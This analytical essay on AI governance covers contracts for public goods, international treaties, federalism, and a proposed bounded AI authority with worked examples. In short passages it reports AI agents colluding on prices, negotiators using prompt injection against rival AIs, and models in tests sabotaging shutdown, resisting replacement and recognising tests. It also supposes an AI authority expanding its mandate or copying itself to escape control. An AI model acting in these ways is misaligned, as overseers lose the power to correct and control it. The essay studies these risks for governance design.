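When many people benefit from a shared good, each may leave the others to pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models a contract in which each person pays $1 toward such a good, but only if at least 90% sign. With 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the good at one cent, 900 signatures would give each signer $9 of value for $1. But each person hopes to be among the 10% who don't pay, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. In a population of 100 million, it can almost always fail even if success would be worth $900 to each person. Requiring everyone to sign would remove the temptation to hold out, but then a single refusal would cancel the contract.

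Forethought initially hoped that superintelligence would make voluntary contracts work, but came to prefer governments that can tax. In its model, people decide once whether to sign, without seeing who else has signed. Forethought spent less time on contracts with several rounds, which might work better because people could stop contributing if others didn't pay.

Unequal wealth also distorts bargains. If the law allows pollution and the downstream town can raise only 50, it can't pay for treatment that costs 60, however much its residents suffer. Krier accepts that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need cash, and proposes vouchers so that everyone can afford a capable agent. A voucher would get the town a better negotiator, but the town would still be 10 short of the cost of treatment. Krier would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighborhood, by equal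 votes instead of payments.

Agents could also collude against the public. Krier hopes the agents of 10,000 residents could unite instantly against a polluting factory, but the agents of ten factories could unite just as quickly. In simulations by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing firms settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude.

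Finally, somebody has to enforce the deals. Krier leaves courts, property rights and the prevention of catastrophes to the state, because nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen. His proposal could replace much ordinary regulation, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument about the gravest dangers. Also, no world court can reliably make a powerful state honor its bargains with other states.

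### How well do AI agents negotiate?

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether agents could do what Krier imagines. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which bargained with one another well over 100,000 times. Warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some agents used prompt injection, inserting text designed to take over the other side's AI. A town with a weak agent could lose a negotiation in ways a human negotiator wouldn't.

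Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from 2025, simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and sold for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when they could easily find the right sellers, but did much worse as the number of options grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. This is a problem for a proposal that depends on millions of agents finding the best deal.

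AI may be more useful as a mediator. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that members of a group might all support. In experiments published in 2024, with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. But participants only had to agree on a statement, while a town that agrees to treat its sewage has to pay for it. Newer models may well be better at negotiating, but they could also be better at bluffing.

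### Grants and transfers between governments

A central government can deal with spillovers without making local decisions. With a matching grant, it pays a fixed share of what a local government spends on a service. The share should equal the proportion of the benefit that goes to outsiders, so that the local government pays only for what its own residents get.

In the two-district example with strong spillovers (*κ* = 0.4), two-thirds of the benefit of district 1's parks goes to district 2, whose residents care more about parks. In return, 18% of the benefit of district 2's parks goes to district 1. If the center pays those shares and raises the money through fixed taxes of 0.04 per resident in district 1 and 0.12 in district 2, the districts choose 0.18 and 0.22 units of parks. Total welfare is then −0.986, the same as when the ideal tailoring center chose the parks itself.

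To set these rates, the center has to know how much each district values parks, so districts again have a reason to misreport. Under a cruder grant, both districts receive the same rate, funded by an equal tax.

| Spillovers (*κ*) | Single matching rate | Welfare, matching grant | Welfare, local choice | Welfare, uniform center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.982 | −0.989 | −1.001 |
| 0.4 | 40% | −1.033 | −1.066 | −1.001 |

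The crude grant does better than local choice when spillovers are moderate or strong. It also does better than uniform parks when spillovers are moderate, but worse when they are strong.

Gordon Myers showed in 1990 that if people can move freely, regional governments may choose to pay one another the transfers that a central government would have ordered. Dietmar Wellisch extended the argument in 1994 to spillovers such as pollution. If one region pollutes another, people leave the polluted region and crowd into the polluter's until both are equally good places to live. The polluter's residents therefore share the harm, and their government has reason to prevent it.

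The argument weakens when people are attached to their homes, because residents who won't leave can suffer without anyone else feeling the effects. It is even weaker between countries, because immigration laws stop most people from moving.

### Many overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations, often without private ownership or state control. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took someone else's spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was, so the rules needed almost no policing.

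Ostrom found that successful communities tended to have clear membership and rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change. They had monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Outside governments let them organize, and larger systems were built from smaller groups. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found good support for these conditions, though the evidence came mostly from local resources such as forests and fisheries.

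Ostrom later argued for a similar approach, called polycentric governance, to global problems such as climate change. Under this approach, many centers of authority overlap, each with some independence. Cities, states and international bodies can start to act without waiting for a world agreement and learn from one another's experiments.

An AI race meets some of Ostrom's conditions. The leading developers are few and know who the others are, and AI could make monitoring cheaper. Her conditions also include small penalties for first violations, but these make sense only if everyone can survive the first violation. A fisher who takes the wrong spot can pay a fine and behave better next time, while a laboratory that loses control of a superintelligence may not get another chance. Polycentric governance therefore seems better suited to problems that build up gradually, such as pollution, or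 to the more ordinary harms of AI.

### A treaty that worked

The best example of global success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every UN member state has joined, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the substances it controls.

The incentives to cooperate were unusually good. The US government estimated that cutting these chemicals would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if no other country did the same. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. Poorer countries had less to gain, so the treaty gave them ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. China and India joined soon afterward.

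The treaty also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 but costs it 0.2 in lost trade for every member. The country then gains from joining only once there are more than 50 members. Such a penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. The treaty also protected countries that joined early by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

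Outsiders could also detect cheating by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had started rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

A treaty on superintelligence could copy some of these features. Few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so members could refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out. But a state gives up much more when it stops pursuing a decisive technology than when it stops making one refrigerant, and superintelligence has no harmless substitute. Members also couldn't detect a secret training run by sampling the atmosphere, as they can with banned refrigerants.

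The Montreal Protocol also encouraged the use of HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, a serious side effect that Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* Separate treaties dealt with ozone and climate, and no central body could settle the conflict between them. Governments did not agree to cut HFCs until 2016.

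### Central institutions run by people

An international body for AI might have noticed such a conflict earlier. Cihon and colleagues looked at the history of trade, environmental and other institutions to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of such a body. A central institution has more influence. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, is influential enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. One institution is also cheaper to take part in than a dozen, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups that can't send people to every meeting.

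The main drawbacks of a central authority are delay and rigidity. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. Talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI could change a great deal in seven and a half years. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, it can block better attempts.

A central institution may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement left out most binding duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of important states could start with narrow agreements and expand them later. They conclude that a central body could be better or worse than many separate ones, depending on its design. Fragmented institutions sometimes merge, as many trade agreements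 did into the WTO, but that took decades.

Governments could also centralize AI development itself. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A merger would end the race between Western companies, though regulation might slow that race anyway. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooled computing power gave the United States a longer lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous moment and still stay ahead. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American AI.

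Forethought gives most weight to the concentration of power. Competing companies have reasons to expose one another's misconduct and to sell their best systems widely, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself. Governments could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but a powerful enough project might ignore them. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", though it says it is very uncertain. A single project run by people would therefore have some of the same dangers as a central AI authority.

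Forethought's later work on moral public goods also favors spreading power widely, but for a different reason. Suppose a million people each value some private luxury a thousand times as much as what the same money would add to a shared good. If each decides alone, they all buy luxuries. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as their own money would buy, which they value a thousand times as much as the luxury. With only a few people in charge, the same agreement wouldn't be worthwhile. Forethought therefore favors broadly shared power together with a government that can tax, and warns against splitting the world into millions of independent communities. But coordination would change nothing if people always wanted to give a fixed share of their income to shared goods, as many donors seem to do now.

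### The proposals of November 2026

Two proposals announced on November 30, 2026, would rely on agreement among existing players. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI laboratories would agree on the limits, which could loosen as safety methods improved. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

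Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four parts: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion.

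Neither proposal yet has all the parts that made the Montreal Protocol work.

| | Montreal Protocol | OpenAI's proposal | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the limits? | Member states | AI laboratories, though OpenAI wants society to decide how far AI should go | G20 governments |
| Who checks? | Member states report, and scientists measure the atmosphere | Not stated | Independent experts, not yet named |
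| What happens to those who refuse or cheat? | Trade restrictions and possible loss of funding | Not stated | Not stated |

How much the missing penalties matter depends on what the laboratories want. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that cautious laboratories need shared rules to avoid being left behind. If every leading laboratory feels this way, they are in an assurance game, where each will hold back if it trusts the others to do the same, and a trusted inspector might be enough. If even one would race regardless, the agreement needs a penalty. A laboratory's own perplexity score wouldn't reassure anyone unless someone else could repeat the test.

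The requirement to show adequate safeguards could also be stricter than it sounds. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. An honest inspector might therefore have to stop every laboratory at the first limit. OpenAI has not said where that limit should be.

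The Manchester Compact has problems with enforcement and timing. G20 agreements are not legally binding, and The Straits Times reports that Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Britain could enforce its own law on developers within its borders, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, puts more emphasis on law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation along with steps the company is taking voluntarily. A national law could be enforced in court, but it would not bind a rival country.

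Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Winning that support may require weaker rules, as it did with the United States in the Paris agreement. An agreement without either country would not stop the most important race, so the approach available for many other problems, in which a smaller group adopts strict rules first and others join later, would work poorly here.

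## Could a central AI authority be kept within a limited mandate?

If treaties turn out to be too weak, states might still want a central AI authority for the gravest dangers. They could limit the risk by giving it a mandate, a list of subjects and powers beyond which it may not act. Rost defines such an arrangement in detail, without recommending it, and calls it bounded superintelligent authority. It has five conditions:

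1. An AI system holds a defined role, and its abilities far exceed those of any person or human institution on many of the subjects that governments deal with.
2. A constitution limits it to a particular area, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly handed to it.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
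5. It needs reauthorization at regular intervals.

For example, states might create an AI inspector to enforce a treaty limiting the number of advanced chips in each country. It could search data centers and order a state to shut one down, but it would have no authority over taxes, schools or the police. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. If it pursued goals of its own, a constitution would do little to limit it.

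### How a mandate grows

Subsidiarity's presumption in favor of local government offers little protection against an expanding mandate, because a system that met Rost's first condition would do almost every job better than local governments. Rost describes three ways the system's mandate could grow and proposes a remedy for each.

The first is voluntary. If the chip inspector does well, legislatures might ask it to track dangerous pathogens, and later to police financial fraud. They vote properly on each transfer, but the total can be more than anyone would have approved at the start. If governments handed over a tenth of their remaining subjects every decade and never took any back, after a century they would have only 35% of the subjects they started with. Rost proposes a rigid constitution that makes further transfers difficult. It should probably require a large majority to hand over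 a subject but only a small one to take it back. Otherwise the rules that slow the mandate's growth would also make earlier transfers hard to reverse.

A crisis can expand the mandate much faster. During a pandemic or a financial collapse, the authority might act outside its mandate, succeed, and receive approval afterward. Rost proposes agreeing in advance on what it may do in an emergency. Under such a rule in ancient Rome, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months, with full powers to preserve the constitution but none to change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost argues that the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies,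 and an AI authority could not be relied on to meet any of these three conditions.

The third way is through unclear boundaries. Chips need electricity, so the inspector might claim authority over power stations, and then over the export of turbines. The better a system is at finding such connections, the more easily it can justify a wider role. Rost proposes that an independent body decide where the boundary lies. Its judges would need enough expertise of their own to reject a technically impressive argument from the system under review.

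Rost expects all three pressures to act at once, but still classes the mandate's growth as a problem that good design might solve. The table gives Rost's full classification.

| What a solution would need | Problems |
|---|---|
| Technical progress | Holding the system accountable; making it accept correction |
| Better institutions | Keeping it within its mandate; avoiding dependence on one system |
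| New political theory | Justifying its decisions to people who can't follow its reasoning; preventing domination |

The middle row may be too optimistic. A court can stop an overreach only if the authority obeys its rulings, so the institutional problem depends partly on the technical problem in the row above. Rost acknowledges this.

### What keeps a human federation within its limits?

Human federations face a milder version of the same problem, since a national government usually has the army and most of the money. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) describes two dilemmas, and measures against one tend to worsen the other. A center that is too strong can overpower the member states, but if it is too weak, the members leave the work to one another and the federation falls apart.

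A constitution can't keep a central AI authority within a limited mandate just by listing its powers. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005) argues that federal rules survive only when they are self-enforcing, meaning that the center and the states each have reason to follow them. In the paper's model, those reasons depend on the benefits the center provides, the penalties it can impose and what a state would lose by leaving.

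As a simplified example, suppose ten states each pay 1 a year for a common defense, and every unit the center spends on a state's behalf is worth 1.5 to that state. A state gets the defense whether or not it pays, so it saves 1 by cheating. If the center catches half of the cheaters, it must fine each of them more than 2 to make cheating unprofitable.

The center might cheat too, by keeping a whole year's payments, but the states would then leave and never pay again. If the center values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, keeping 10% of the payments every year is worth the same to it as taking everything once. The states therefore have to let it keep at least 10%. The most it can keep depends on how much a state loses by leaving, assuming states discount the future at the same rate.

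| Cost of leaving, in years of payments | Largest share the center can keep |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 100% |

A state that can leave for free will do so once the defense is worth less than its payment, but if leaving costs as much as ten years of payments, the states have no reason to leave even when the center spends nothing on defense. Follesdal gives an early example of a society whose members could leave. In Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, the head of a tribe could withdraw from a chief's rule, which gave the tribes more power to make the chief serve their interests.

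States that stay can also resist, but usually only together. Suppose it takes six of the ten to force the center to back down. If each state is unsure whether the center has broken the rules, and independently has a 50% chance of joining in, at least six will join 38% of the time. If the violation is obvious and each has a 90% chance of joining, they succeed 99.8% of the time. In de Figueiredo's model, the constitution defines in advance for every state what counts as a violation, so that they can all respond to the same one.

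Elections are a less dependable safeguard. According to the political scientist Bednar, they both discourage a central government from taking over state powers and encourage it to do so, because politicians may care more about staying in office than about how a policy affects voters or the federation. Bednar sees this as a possible reason for courts to step in.

A highly capable AI center would easily meet the first requirement, that it be strong enough to stop members from cheating. If it caught 90% of cheats, a fine of just over 1.1 would be enough. The second requirement, that members be able to resist together, would be much harder to meet. Leaving would become harder as governments lost the staff who used to do the authority's job. The authority could also take from some states and reward others, since in this example it needs to keep only five of the ten states content. It could also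 expand in steps too small or too technical for anyone to call a clear violation.

In the model, the center restrains itself because it wants next year's payments from the members. An AI system that could get money, electricity and hardware without the members' help would not have that reason to restrain itself.

### The European Union's early-warning system

The EU has tried a formal procedure for members to object together when they think the center is overreaching, described in the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*. When the Commission, which drafts EU laws, makes a proposal, each country's parliament has eight weeks to argue that it breaches subsidiarity. Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two. If objections reach a third of all votes (a "yellow card"), the Commission must review the proposal but can keep it if it gives reasons.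 If they reach a majority (an "orange card") and the Commission still keeps the proposal, the European Parliament or the member governments can reject it.

Parliaments issued the first yellow card in 2012, against a proposal known as Monti II on the right to strike when companies operate across borders. The EU's top court had recently protected this right less strongly than many countries did, and several parliaments feared that the proposal would write the court's approach into law (Goldoni, *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation*, 2014). Twelve parliaments or chambers objected, casting 19 votes when 18 were needed. According to LSE's *The story of the first yellow card shows that national parliaments can* (2015), a Belgian chamber cast the 18th vote at about three in the afternoon, and the Dutch lower house added the 19th at about seven that evening, despite a government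 minister's protests.

The Commission withdrew Monti II that September. It said it had found no breach of subsidiarity and was withdrawing the proposal because it was unlikely to win enough political support. The EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, praised the Commission for accepting "the democratic decision of the national parliaments". The LSE account fits the evidence better than either explanation. The proposal would very probably have failed anyway, but the yellow card forced the Commission to decide right away what to do with it. Monti II also needed the unanimous consent of the member governments, so any one of them could have blocked it. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a yellow card can stop a proposal that has the support it needs.

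The next two yellow cards suggest that it can't. Parliaments objected to a European Public Prosecutor's Office in 2013 and to new rules for workers sent abroad by their employers in 2016, but the Commission kept both proposals. Twenty countries later set up the prosecutor's office among themselves, so the others at least did not have to join. Parliaments have never issued an orange card. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) found little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response to parliaments' objections. Two disputes under the system reached the EU's court, which found no breach in either. A conference of parliamentary committees has asked to lower the threshold to a quarter of the votes, but Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require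 treaty change* reports that the Commission opposes this.

Legal scholars also disagree about which objections the parliaments were entitled to raise. Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat argued that Monti II did not breach subsidiarity and that the parliaments had objected to its content instead. Goldoni replied that a narrow subsidiarity test is biased toward the center, because it takes the center's objective as given and covers only who can best achieve it. If the objective is a common European market, the EU will always look better placed than a single country.

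This matters a great deal for an AI authority, which would nearly always be judged best able to achieve a given aim. Members would have to be able to reject the aim itself, and they would need a stronger procedure than the EU's. Perhaps objections from a third of them could suspend a new power until a court had ruled on it. The EU's eight weeks is a long time for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, so members would do better to review whole categories of decisions before the authority began making them.

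### Four ways to limit an AI authority

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) start from the view that some advanced AI systems no longer work merely as tools. They treat these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and map how five kinds of power flow among the four: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They propose borrowing from federalism and the separation of powers so that each actor can check the others. In the case of the chip inspector, the map would show a worrying concentration of power if one system gathered the evidence, published the only account of it and ordered the penalties.

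Critics can object that an AI system is a poor check on the company that owns it, and that calling it an actor gives the company someone else to blame. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues stress that they are describing what these systems do, not treating them as persons. They also argue that the law is already unclear about who is responsible when a firm's AI system in effect makes a decision. This reasonably answers the objection about blame, but it doesn't make the system independent of its owner. Their plan also relies on the institutions of liberal democracies and leaves other kinds of state to separate research, but a worldwide authority would have to bind those states too.

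Another approach is to divide the authority among several AI systems with different objectives. One might inspect data centers while a second audited the inspector and a third helped states challenge its findings. Rost thinks this could remove the danger of relying on a single system. But AI systems tend to share errors, and they might also cooperate against the people they serve. Suppose each system misses 20% of violations, including 5% that fall into a blind spot they all share, and that their other errors are independent. Two systems together would miss about 7%, three would miss 5.4%, and ten would still miss 5%. Even 7% is much better than 20%, and developers might be able to shrink the blind spot by using different data and designs. Cooperation among the systems is harder to rule out, which is a reason to let a human court make the final decision in a dispute.

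With an expiry date, an authority's supporters must win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to abolish it. If either vote requires six of ten members, five opponents can block renewal but can't abolish the authority. Expiry also gives governments a regular occasion to take powers back. In the earlier example, governments were left with 35% of their subjects after a century. If they also reclaimed a tenth of the transferred subjects each decade, they would have 55%.

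A vote to renew may be a formality by the time it comes. A government that dismissed its own inspectors fifteen years ago can't easily vote to do without the AI inspector, even if it dislikes the system. The remedy is expensive but fairly simple. Members could keep a smaller human inspectorate at work throughout, and switch the AI system off for a month every year to find out whether they could still manage without it. They could also let its powers expire one at a time, so that no single vote threatened the whole treaty.

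The last design keeps money, electricity, hardware and police under human control. The authority could order a data center to close, but only national officials could carry out the order. Because the authority would still depend on its members, it would again have the motive for restraint found in the model of federalism. The other dilemma would also return, since a state that controls the resources can use them to escape enforcement. If one country hosted all the hardware, it could shut the authority down when its own violations were discovered.

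Spreading the system's resources across countries would help. Suppose seven countries each host one site, and the system needs five sites to run. At least three countries would have to withdraw their sites to stop it. This protects against a few cheating states and, up to a point, against an authority that exceeds its mandate. It wouldn't protect against a system able to copy itself to other computers or persuade five governments to leave it running.

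### Would the system accept correction?

All these designs assume that the system stops when people tell it to. Rost sees three ways this could happen. The system might sincerely value accepting human limits, but creating such a system would mean solving alignment, which nobody has done. Engineers might build limits that the system could not get around however capable it was, but nobody has yet shown how to do this for a highly capable system. Or the system might not be capable enough to get around its limits, which contradicts the first of the five conditions. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that a very capable system would conclude on its own that accepting correction keeps people's trust and so helps it govern well.

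In research from 2025 and 2026, advanced models usually stopped or changed course when people told them to. But in some staged tests, models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, or took harmful steps to avoid being replaced. Clearer instructions and additional training made this rarer but didn't reliably eliminate it. Researchers often can't tell whether a model was protecting itself or just pursuing its task, though the difference may not matter much to an official trying to switch it off. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring.

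Even perfect test results would leave considerable doubt. If a model accepted correction in every one of 300 tests, its true rate of resistance could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, an authority that received 50 corrections a year would resist one every two years on average. Researchers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower the plausible maximum to 0.1%, and that figure would hold in office only if the system behaved there as it had in the tests.

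States could avoid much of this problem by giving up Rost's first condition. A chip inspector needs to be very good at finding chips, but it doesn't need to surpass people at persuasion, hacking or military strategy. A narrower system would be less useful in an unforeseen emergency, but states could still check most of its work and would have a much better chance of switching it off.

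## How do these tests sort actual decisions?

An AI system should get only as much of a decision as the job requires. This rule suits the AI chip inspector, and it also suits much more ordinary decisions. It comes last in the procedure below because people first need to know whom a decision affects and what could go wrong with it.

1. Find the smallest level that contains the main spillovers.
2. Ask how much preferences vary within that level. If they vary a lot, the larger body should settle only what affects outsiders, such as a minimum standard, and leave the rest to smaller ones.
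3. Find out who has the relevant knowledge and how quickly someone must decide.
4. Ask whether anyone would notice a mistake and could still reverse it.
5. Ask who can remove the decider, and whether the people affected are among them.
6. Give the AI system the smallest part of the decision right that secures the gain, whether that is proposing, approving, carrying out or reviewing.

The level comes first because it determines whose preferences, knowledge and votes count in the later steps, but the steps aren't ranked by importance. The last step is a presumption in favor of people, which doesn't come from subsidiarity. It is there because a government can easily give an AI system more power later, but will struggle to take power back once it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. A large enough gain in speed or accuracy can still override the presumption.

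### Balancing an electricity grid

A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. In Europe, the current alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz) when the two are equal, and more slowly when demand exceeds supply. If the frequency falls too far, protective devices disconnect some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

All the generators on a connected grid slow down together, so the grid is the smallest level that contains the spillovers. A grid often doesn't match any unit of government. Most of Texas has its own grid, while the grid on the European mainland serves about 400 million people in more than 20 countries.

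Speed then rules out a human decision. The frequency of a 50-hertz grid that suddenly loses power starts to fall at a rate of

50 × *P* / (2*E*) hertz per second,

where *P* is the missing power and *E* is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. If a grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1.5 gigawatts, the frequency falls by about 0.31 hertz per second. In Great Britain, automatic disconnection starts at 48.8 hertz, which this grid would reach in under four seconds if nothing responded. After a lightning strike in August 2019, Britain lost several power sources almost at once. Reserves slowed the fall, but the frequency still reached 48.8 hertz in little more than a minute, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. They all had power again within 45 minutes.

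This doesn't require a central decision-maker to collect local knowledge. Any generator can measure the frequency where it is and adjust its output, much as the businesses in Hayek's example used less tin when the price rose. Simple controllers have done this for decades, so an AI system may not need to be given any part of the decision. It could still help by forecasting wind and demand, or by running batteries within limits that engineers set. Which neighborhoods should lose power first is a question of values, and people can answer it months in advance.

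Automatic responses can also combine to make a problem worse. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power when rising voltage caused protective devices to disconnect one generator after another, which raised the voltage further. Engineers therefore have to review how the controls behave together as well as individually. But the failure was obvious, and power was back almost everywhere by the next morning. If a grid stored enough energy to give operators several minutes, the case for leaving the decision to software would be much weaker.

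### Deciding who gets a welfare benefit

Oates argued that towns with generous benefits may attract poor residents and lose rich ones. The natural level for setting benefit rules is therefore the nation, or a state if people rarely move there to get a better benefit. The facts of a claim are local, though, since the claimant and her employer know which weeks she worked.

Australia's welfare department disregarded that knowledge in its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. The Conversation notes that this reduced human investigation of the discrepancies.

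Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, the software calculates an overpayment of $425 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for $5,525, even though she owes nothing.

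The New Daily (2023) reports that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

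Robodebt was a simple automated rule, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out it was not technically an AI system. The official inquiry called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A modern AI system might have noticed that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight. But the inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal, so they might well have ignored a warning from software too.

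People also noticed the errors long before the government stopped making them. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, but the government kept issuing debts based only on averaging until November 2019. Tribunals rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but each ruling helped one person and left the rule in place. If 1% of the 381,000 had appealed and won, more than 377,000 would still have had a wrongful debt. People also had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes for work done as far back as 2010.

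The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, publication of the algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. The last proposal is less prominent but deals most directly with what went wrong. A stronger version would suspend an automated rule for everyone once a tribunal had found it unlawful.

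The deciding test here is whether people can notice and reverse errors. Software can flag suspicious claims, and it can approve payments because a mistaken payment costs the government a modest amount that it can often recover. But an official should decide whether to refuse, suspend or reclaim a benefit, because a person without savings may lose her home before an appeal succeeds. The official also needs the power to depart from the rule, since one who could only confirm the $5,525 debt would not have protected the student. Dedyaev describes New York's system for unemployment claims as often suspending or denying payments without human input at first, which by this standard leaves too much of the decision to software.

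The answer would change if outside auditors found that software wrongly refused fewer people than officials did, and if payments continued during appeals, which would make a refusal nearly as easy to reverse as a payment.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Most orders are for harmless research, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. Companies therefore compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check whether customers who order one have a good reason.

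A pandemic that started in one country could reach all the others, so only the global level covers all the spillovers. Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids is also a weakest-contributor problem. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026), Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Suppliers that skip screening can charge less and deliver faster. In one test, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening group, shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a made-up organization with no laboratory.

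No world body can order suppliers to screen, so national governments have to enforce the rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026, and that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy from approved suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers and report flagged orders. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

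The government divides the work among several agencies. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards and verifies the screeners, while the health department keeps the public list of approved suppliers. The earlier framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

Privately funded buyers are exempt, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap for people who split up their orders (王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026). Congress is considering two bills that would cover more of the market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing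 an open letter calling for a legal requirement (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

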